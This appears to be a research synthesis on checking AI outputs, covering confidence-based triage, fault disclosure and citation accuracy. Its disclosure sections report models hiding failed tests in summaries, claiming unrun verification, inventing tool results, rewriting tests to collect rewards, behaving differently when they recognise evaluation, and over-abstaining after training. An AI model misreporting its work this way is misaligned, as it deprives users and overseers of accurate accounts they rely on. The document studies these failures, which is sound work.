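Coverage is the share of outputs accepted without review, and risk is the error rate among those outputs. The next table shows the trade-off between them in a hypothetical pilot of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.77. A false flag is a correct output sent to review.

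| Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk | Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 45 | 5.6% | 200 | 55 | 145 |
| 60% | 20 | 3.3% | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 600 | 92 | 508 |

With each step down the table, the reviewer finds fewer errors for the same amount of reading. In the least confident fifth, the reviewer reads fewer than four outputs per error. Finding an error takes 8 outputs in the next fifth and about 17 in the one after that, and it would take 50 in the most confident 40%.

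The fourth step also takes work. Someone who checks 300 accepted outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies this kind of statistical bound to the cases its system clears automatically, and also measures the share of wrong decisions that escape review. *READY or Not* adds that the evaluation must include how well people handle the flagged cases, because human review doesn't guarantee a correct result.

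### How much discrimination triage needs

The following table uses the burden formula to show how the burden changes with AUROC when a reviewer reads only the fifth of outputs in which the model is least confident. It uses the earlier figures (1,000 outputs, 4% wrong, 80% detection, 5 hours per escaped error) and assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

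| AUROC | Share of the errors in that fifth | Errors escaped | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 34 | 190 h |
| 0.71 | 46% | 25 | 150 h |
| 0.79 | 59% | 21 | 130 h |
| 0.85 | 71% | 17 | 112 h |
| 0.95 | 92% | 11 | 81 h |

Reading everything takes 148 hours and misses 8 errors, so triage starts to save time overall at an AUROC of about 0.72. But triage always misses more errors, so the saving depends on how much time each missed error adds. At an AUROC of 0.79, reading everything again takes less time overall once a missed error adds more than about 6.4 hours.

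Published AUROC values fall in the middle of this table. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews the literature and finds that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One study it cites found an average of 0.79 over 30 model-task combinations. Many of these measurements come from older models such as GPT-4.

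Yona and her coauthors also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To get its errors down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. In triage, these right answers are kept, but they are false flags that a reviewer has to read.

False flags also become more common as models improve. At an AUROC of 0.79, the least confident 200 of 1,000 outputs contain about 24 errors if the error rate is 4%, but only about 6 if it is 1%. At the 1% rate, the reviewer would read about 194 correct outputs to find those 6 errors.

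### Training a model to report its confidence

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true or false and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), this measure became better calibrated as models grew, with the right prompt. But post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to worsen calibration. Yona and colleagues cite several works, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, that found good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it.

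Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a likely cause, because it usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01. The researchers proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right, along with its true probability of being right, so the model gains nothing by giving bad answers that it can safely disown.

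They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In most cases, one or both paragraphs were missing. The next table compares the resulting model with a Qwen2.5-7B trained on the ordinary reward.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
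| With the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for triage. The new reward made it moderately useful, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the average probability of the ordinary model's answer tokens, which was not trained as a confidence signal, ranked answers slightly better. Its AUROC was 0.72 on the original task, despite an ECE of 0.36.

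Later work has found a practical obstacle in that models tend to reuse the same few percentages when stating their confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this bunching persists throughout reinforcement learning. Training first on varied confidence targets improved both calibration and discrimination under all five methods tested. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors came with low confidence after calibration training. This helps a reviewer find errors as long as confidence in correct answers doesn't fall too, but the paper notes that it also became more conservative.

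### Stronger models and the quality of the signal

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, generally state their confidence more accurately. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode cut its ECE on trivia questions from 0.207 to 0.063 and raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.807.

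But calibration often improved much more than discrimination. Between Qwen2.5 and a reasoning model built on it, ECE on the same trivia questions fell by two thirds, from 0.129 to 0.042, while AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, none of the six reasoning models had an AUROC above 0.60, so their confidence would hardly have helped a reviewer.

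More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong however long they reasoned, the models' confidence rose with the length of the reasoning. From low to high reasoning effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place on a particular day could answer. Random guessing at 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models had worse (higher) scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, came last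 with 0.367.

Brier scores, where lower is better, also depend on accuracy, so a useful baseline is the score from stating one's overall accuracy as the confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, which gives a baseline of 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question answered 70.5% correctly, which gives a baseline of 0.208, and scored 0.105. This is one person on one test, but that person's doubts were much more informative than the model's.

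Other studies from 2026 give a mixed picture:

- *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and a much smaller open model the same 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125).
- In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best model in the study's June cohort was 7.8 points more confident when right than when wrong. In its July cohort the best figure was 12.4 points.
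- *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether text contained hallucinations. Two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the specialized judging models in the test.

Size and reasoning therefore tend to help, but a buyer can't assume that a newer or more accurate model states its confidence more reliably. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used models to extract facts from police crash reports and found that the best-calibrated model wasn't the most accurate. It concludes that buying a better model doesn't remove the need for an audit.

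### When the subject changes

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking of answers by confidence holds up better on new subjects than the percentages do. On datasets unlike the training questions, AUROC barely changed (0.69 to 0.68), while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A reviewer could still read the least confident answers first on a new subject, but a threshold chosen on the old one would let through an unknown number of errors. Results from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* support this. Among its specialized judges, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained only 15%. An organization therefore needs a new pilot sample for each kind of work, and labeling those samples adds to the work of triage.

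Stated confidence also sometimes fails to rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but for factual recall the gains were modest. A model that has solved a mathematical problem has a derivation to check, which it lacks when it half-remembers a date. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the most informative signal changed with the task and the model.

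### Confident errors

A reviewer who checks only answers below a confidence threshold will miss the errors above it, so the threshold's usefulness depends on how many errors those are. Results for older models vary. On a Chinese nursing exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more on 94% of its wrong answers. On clinical questions, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that the same model's confidence averaged only 59% on wrong answers, but this was barely below its 64% average on right answers. Most of the specialized judges in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* made 10% to 30% of their errors at 90% confidence or above. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered wrongly despite having the right knowledge, 9% to 43% of the errors came with high certainty,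 depending on the model and the measure.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the errors that remain are harder to flag. They asked two small open models factual questions in many equivalent wordings and identified stubborn errors, for which no wording produced either the right answer or any sign of doubt. When the prompts demanded an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were stubborn, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of these on average. When one of the prompts allowed "I don't know", only 4% were stubborn, but the detectors missed 50% of those.

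This supports the skeptics about each remaining error, but undetected stubborn errors became rarer overall, which supports the optimists. Multiplying the figures gives a drop from about 12 in every 100 wrong answers to about 2. Most of the others became errors where the model voiced doubt under at least one wording, which a reviewer who sees only one wording might miss. The detectors varied widely, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

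### Abstention and its price

A model that abstains does the triage itself. AA-Omniscience tests whether models abstain when they lack knowledge, while Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on questions that nobody could answer as asked. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and another model judges whether each response abstains. (It agreed with human labels 88% of the time.)

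Across 20 models from 2025 and earlier, size had almost no effect on how often a model abstained. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. The two reasoning-trained models often invented missing information, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that it was missing.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found instead that larger reasoning models tend to be better at abstaining. Reasoning training has harmed abstention more consistently. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions, found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, and attributed this to the training. It proposed rewarding shorter reasoning as a remedy and tested this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

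Developers can easily make a model abstain more, but this may only add false flags. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to abstain. After the training, it abstained on 89.7% of the questions where it should, up from 57.0%. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy across all answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. Its accuracy on the ones it attempted also fell, from 60.5% to 57.4%, when it should have risen if the model had been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. This is partly because the training taught it to abstain whenever the documents it was given lacked the answer, even if it knew the answer.

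### Hedging, and what readers do with it

Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge when unsure instead of abstaining. The wording of each answer should match the model's internal confidence, so that "I'm fairly sure" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call this faithful uncertainty, and argue it is achievable because the model's words only have to match its own state, not the outside world. The user still gets the correct answers that abstention would have withheld, and can treat hedged answers as hypotheses.

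The proposal would make an existing signal easier for a reviewer to see, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues accept this limit. They call confident errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them. Models are also far from the goal. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that their hedges match their internal uncertainty poorly, and that leading methods for improving factual calibration make the match worse. Fine-tuning on fixed examples of doubt can also train a model to say "I don't know" about facts it has learned since the examples were labelled.

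To be useful, hedges also have to change what readers do, and the evidence for that is weak. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Participants' accuracy was 66% without the information and between 62% and 65% with it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

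Two of the formats changed behavior in unhelpful ways. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (73% against 67%). Those who saw scores for each step clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and ran fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that the diagram of steps seemed clear enough to replace outside checking. The single score had neither effect, and people who saw it reported searching the web more often when the model was wrong than when it was right.

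The participants were laypeople, and the scores came from an old model that was often confident when wrong, so better scores might have helped them more. Wording also affected reliance in an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a weaker effect.

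## Whether models report faults in their own work

A confidence figure applies only to the answer, so a reviewer can't use it to learn what happened while the model was working. A coding agent may be right that its change works but have skipped a check the user asked for, or it may report the result of a test it never ran. Disclosure means reporting such faults. It should be easier than judging how doubtful an answer is, because a failing test is in the session record, while a model may have no way to tell whether a half-remembered date is right.

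Longer tasks make disclosure more important. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fault, a 10-step task has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-step task about 63%. The reviewer also sees less of the work. They can read a single function in full, but when an agent has worked on forty files, they will probably read its closing summary and then decide which files to open, if any. If the summary leaves out a failing test, the reviewer may never find it.

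### Summaries of coding sessions that went wrong

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a direct test of whether models report faults in their own work. Researchers took transcripts of coding sessions from earlier training runs in which something had clearly gone wrong, such as failed tests, a missing feature that the user had requested, or a design decision made without the user's approval. They chose sessions in which the original model had then misled the user in its final summary.

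They then gave each transcript to the model under test as if it had done the work itself, and added a user message asking for a summary, which kept the model from going back to finish the task. Some messages asked for a status report and others for the description that programmers attach to a proposed change. Some were neutral, while others began with praise: "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counted as dishonest if it left out the failures, even if it contained nothing false.

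Anthropic plots the results in a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the card, gives these values:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

Anthropic's text doesn't repeat the exact percentages, but it is consistent with the pattern of more than 50% for previous models and a small regression from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

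The fall from 65.2% to 4.6%, a factor of 14, is far too large to be noise. The order of the last three models is less certain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the 1.4-point gap must come from the safeguards or from chance. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that differences between the two could be used to estimate the error in Anthropic's tests. Still, Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos 5 and did about as well or better, so greater ability alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

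Sonnet 4.6 presumably hid failures much less often in ordinary use than in this test, because the researchers picked sessions that had already produced a misleading summary. If earlier Claude models produced those sessions, the choice also favors newer models, as user-flagged conversations do in OpenAI's factuality tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts are shorter than similar ones from real use, though it expects models' relative performance to carry over. The failures were also obvious, so the test measures whether a model mentions a problem it has almost certainly seen, which is easier than noticing a subtle one.

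### Vague reports, invented results and false claims of testing

A model can disclose a fault in a way that a hurried reader will miss. Anthropic also gave its models small data-analysis jobs with planted flaws. In one job, two of 42 user records had no age, and the existing script counted those users as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, described them as the script's convention, and noted that they lowered the results. Mythos 5 identified the flaw in all of these tests, but it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to present a mistake as a deliberate choice.

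Mythos 5 also made things up more often than Opus 4.8 when something it needed was missing. When a prompt called for a tool the model didn't have, Mythos 5 did this in 13% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 5%. When a prompt referred to an attachment or earlier conversation that didn't exist, the rates were 18% and 9%. Anthropic links this to Mythos 5's greater readiness to attempt an answer, which also raised its number of correct answers on factual questions. Anthropic built the tool test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

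Instructing models to disclose faults helps only partly. In another test, models solved problems on Anthropic's internal systems, where loose access permissions could expose the answers. Even when the prompt told Mythos 5 to report any leaked information it saw, it failed to in about 25% of the episodes where it saw some. Prompts that described using leaks as "cheating" made all the Claude models less likely to mention them. But when a follow-up message asked specifically about leaks, the models reported seeing them in the vast majority of cases. A reviewer who suspects a particular shortcut can therefore learn a good deal by asking about it.

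Some of the clearest failures come from real work at Anthropic. The card describes five from 886 internal uses of a near-final Mythos 5, and Digital Applied summarizes them. In one, the agent rebuilt a revenue workflow and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user ran it. In another, the agent reported no change in errors after a software release, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They show why a reviewer should ask which checks the agent ran, since "verified" can mean a much narrower check than the reader assumes.

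Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is also less honest under pressure, in that it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. The card doesn't list the code-summary test among its evaluations, so there is no direct update to the 4.6%.

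Users of Fable 5.2, the November model, may see a more manageable fault. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes stops a long task early and ends with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. Someone still has to finish the work, but the user can tell from the closing message that it is incomplete.

All of these test scores may also be too high, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. Nobody has published an estimate of any effect on the honesty scores.

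### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make disclosure a separate task. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a system message asks the model for a second output, called a confession, after it completes its main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model then assesses how far it followed explicit and implied instructions, and lists any shortcuts, tricks and uncertainties. In training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, regardless of the quality of the answer.

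OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate so that confessing doesn't reduce the model's reward for the task. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point if the tests pass, and the model gets the point by rewriting the tests. If the model lost the point for admitting this, training would favor keeping quiet. Under OpenAI's scheme, the model keeps the point and earns a further reward for an honest confession. Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar of OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and keep what it gained from the bad behavior.

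The confession reward doesn't discourage the model from rewriting the tests, so a person still has to deal with the result. The method also relies on a true confession being easier to produce than a false one that would satisfy the grader. That is plausible when the session record shows what happened, but less so when the grader can't tell what happened.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its faults separately from its main answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the model often confessed to faults it had left out of its main answer, and that training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

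The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to admit 22% of its faults, and if it misbehaved in 10%, it failed to admit 44%. A reviewer needs to know the share of faults that go unadmitted, because the confession is supposed to reveal faults the reviewer doesn't already know about.

### Write-ups that overstate the result

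Results from long research tasks are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that would match a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

The same model, Fable 5, hid failures in only 4.6% of Anthropic's coding summaries, and OpenAI described fabricated facts as very rare when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These results are consistent, because a model could report every failed run and still draw too strong a conclusion from the rest. A summary either mentions a failing test or omits it, but the importance of a research result is a matter of judgment, and the log doesn't show where a modest gain becomes an exaggerated one.

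Fable 5's successors seem to have a similar weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This fault is awkward for a reviewer because correcting it takes knowledge of the field as well as access to the log.

Agents also still sometimes make outright false statements about their own actions. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which one of its agents falsely denied something it had done.

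### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is one that mentions no fault. How far it should reassure a reviewer depends on three rates:

- f is the share of tasks that contain a fault.
- t is the disclosure rate, the share of faulty tasks on which the model reports the fault.
- a is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound tasks on which the model reports a fault anyway.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a task with a clean report is faulty:

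P(fault | clean report) = f(1 − t) / [f(1 − t) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks contain a fault (f = 20%), and the model raises a false alarm on 5% of the 800 sound ones. It then gives clean reports on the other 760. The number of clean reports on faulty tasks depends on the disclosure rate.

| Disclosure rate | Clean reports on faulty tasks | All clean reports | Chance that a clean report hides a fault |
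|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 20% |
| 35% | 130 | 890 | 15% |
| 75% | 50 | 810 | 6% |
| 95% | 10 | 770 | 1.3% |

In the first row, the model reports a fault equally often whether or not there is one, so the chance that an output is wrong is still 20% after a clean report. The 35% and 95% rows are close to the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 on the code-summary test. With the earlier example's invented costs, reading was worthwhile when more than about 2.6% of outputs were wrong. Here, the disclosure rate has to reach about 90% before the error rate among outputs with clean reports falls below that level.

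Putting Fable 5's 95% straight into the formula would be a mistake, because a model can report only the faults it notices, and the code-summary test used conspicuous ones. If a model notices 60% of its faults and reports 95% of those, its overall disclosure rate is 57%. About 10% of its clean reports then omit a fault, so the reviewer should keep reading them. An unreported fault has the same effect on the reviewer whether the model ignored it or missed it. Anthropic concedes that there is no clear line between the two, but expects ignoring to become the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors.

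False alarms matter mainly because they give reviewers more to read. If 200 of 1,000 tasks contain faults, a model that discloses 95% of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of its sound work flags 230 tasks, 190 of them faulty, which would be excellent triage. If it flagged half of its sound work, reviewers would have to read 590 tasks to find the same 190.

Some evidence suggests that training encourages unnecessary caveats. The Fable 5 card reports that when researchers suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being graded, the model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls and remarked less often on its own good conduct. The content of its solutions mostly stayed the same. The researchers tested this in training environments where the grader was especially easy to game, and Anthropic found little awareness of being graded in real internal use.

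A lower fault rate can make disclosure look better than it is. If 5% of tasks are faulty and the model discloses 35% of the faults, about 3.5% of clean reports are for faulty tasks. That risk is lower than in the 75% row of the table, but mostly because faults are rarer. The risk was 5% before anyone read the report, so a clean report lowers it by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Reviewers who open only the tasks that agents flag never see the faults that agents leave out, so the agents will seem to report every fault. To estimate how often agents disclose faults, reviewers need to check a random sample of the tasks where agents reported none, similar to the spot checks needed for triage.

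## Cited sources and whether they make claims checkable

Confidence figures and reports of faults come from the model, but a citation points to evidence outside it. A doctor who doubts the dose in an answer can open the cited guideline and check the dose there. The optimistic argument's third premise is that such evidence makes answers quicker to check.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected references as it browsed the web, so that the people rating its answers could judge them without researching every question themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotes. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems as forerunners and tests how well current models support their answers with sources.

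### How a model comes to cite a source

A model with access to sources can cite them in three main ways:

- Retrieval before writing: a search system finds pages that probably contain the answer, and a program puts their text into the prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them and adds a citation to each statement. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, describe this as the basic design of AI search engines.
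- Search during the work: a "deep research" agent plans, searches, reads and searches again, often dozens of times, to produce a long report.
- Attaching sources afterwards: the model writes the answer first, and a later step looks for pages that match it. Such a page may agree with a claim, but the claim didn't come from it.

Deep research can put several steps between a source and the sentence that cites it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one agent makes a plan, others write short research notes with their own references, and a writing agent turns the notes into a report. If a note contains a wrong date, the report can repeat the error alongside a valid link.

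A model can also state a fact it learned in training and cite a page on the same subject that never mentions that fact. Without search, it may have to generate the reference from its training too.

### What each kind of failure costs to find

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

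An invented source is the easiest failure to find, because opening a link takes seconds and a program can do it. References without a working link take longer to check. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, 5 of the 27 GPT-5.3 responses that included references cited articles that the researchers could confirm only by searching manually.

Someone has to read a real source to find out whether it supports a claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report which stated that the UK competition regulator closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024. The link led to the right government page, but the timetable there gave the date as 3 November. Technical sources take longer to check. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims about research papers, which took them around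 10 hours. If each of them spent that long, that is about 5 minutes per claim.

A selective or unreliable source can be the failure that takes the most work to detect, because the cited page does contain the claim. The reviewer has to know or find out what better sources contain, which is the research the citation was supposed to make unnecessary.

A claim with a bad citation can still be true. Another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* gave the correct price for a corporate takeover, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. The citation failure rates below therefore measure how often the reader will have to look elsewhere to check a claim, not the error rate, e, in the burden formula.

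### Links to pages that never existed

Invented references are the best-known failure, partly because lawyers have filed briefs that cite nonexistent cases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages, had no copy from any date. This could misclassify a real page that nobody archived. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented, and between 5% and 18% didn't work, including the invented ones.

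The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent invented 13.3%, but OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this.

This problem has a simple remedy. The researchers gave three models a link checker, 83 lines of code long, and let them correct their own citations. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it, but in a sample of these, nearly nine in ten were live or merely blocked. But the remedy needs a competent model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

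A bibliographic reference can be wrong in more ways than a link can. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that earlier models often invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3*, 2 of the 27 GPT-5.3 responses had invalid references, another 11 had at least one reference that was outdated or generic, and 9 had fully valid references.

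### Real sources that don't support the claim

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a testing system called SourceCheckup. The system generated 1,200 questions from pages on two medical reference sites and a Reddit forum, split each model's answer into separate statements, and had GPT-4 compare every statement with every source in the answer. GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

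With web search, 99% of GPT-4's links worked, but its sources supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its answers were fully supported. For four models without search, 41% to 69% of links worked, and sources supported 14% to 42% of statements. The test was lenient, because a statement counted as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else.

GPT-4's unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. It made about six statements per answer, and 69% of its statements were supported. If each statement's support were independent of the others, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54% were. One reason is that over 20% of its answers had no sources. Another is that support varied with the type of question. Close to 80% of answers to questions from the Mayo Clinic's site were fully supported, compared with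 about 30% for questions from Reddit. A reviewer who knows this can concentrate on questions like those from Reddit.

*HalluHard* is a harder and more recent test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns, and every prompt outside programming calls for inline citations. The judging system opens the cited sources in full, including PDFs, because search-result snippets often omit the passage that matters. It records a reference failure if the source is missing or misidentified, and a content failure if the source doesn't support what the model wrote.

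| Model | Failure rate, all four subjects | Reference failures, research papers | Content failures, research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most reference failures but left many content failures, which take minutes rather than seconds to find. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. On legal questions, search didn't help GPT-5.2 (33.5% without it, 35.6% with it).

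Failures became more common in later turns of the conversations that called for citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, so a reviewer who finds one should search for it in the rest of the conversation. These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the questions were designed to require obscure detail. The judge also agreed with the two postgraduates on only 88% of content decisions.

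### Deep research and the newest models

Deep research tools do no better. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the tools they audited. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of statements had no support in the listed sources. A model made these judgments, and its verdicts matched human ones only moderately well (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between tools mean little.

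Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who only checks that a link opens a relevant page would therefore miss most of the failures.

Newer models did not consistently do better:

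| Study | Older and newer model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, no search | GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5.2 thinking | Failures fell from 64.8% to 53.8% |
| Onweller and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Supported claims fell from 58.8% to 47.7% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Supported claims fell from 76.8% to 54.2% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Supported claims rose from 51.8% to 58.7% |

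The amount of searching may matter more than the model's age. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its tools, sources supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, the share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. If so, citations are least reliable in the long reports that would save a person the most research.

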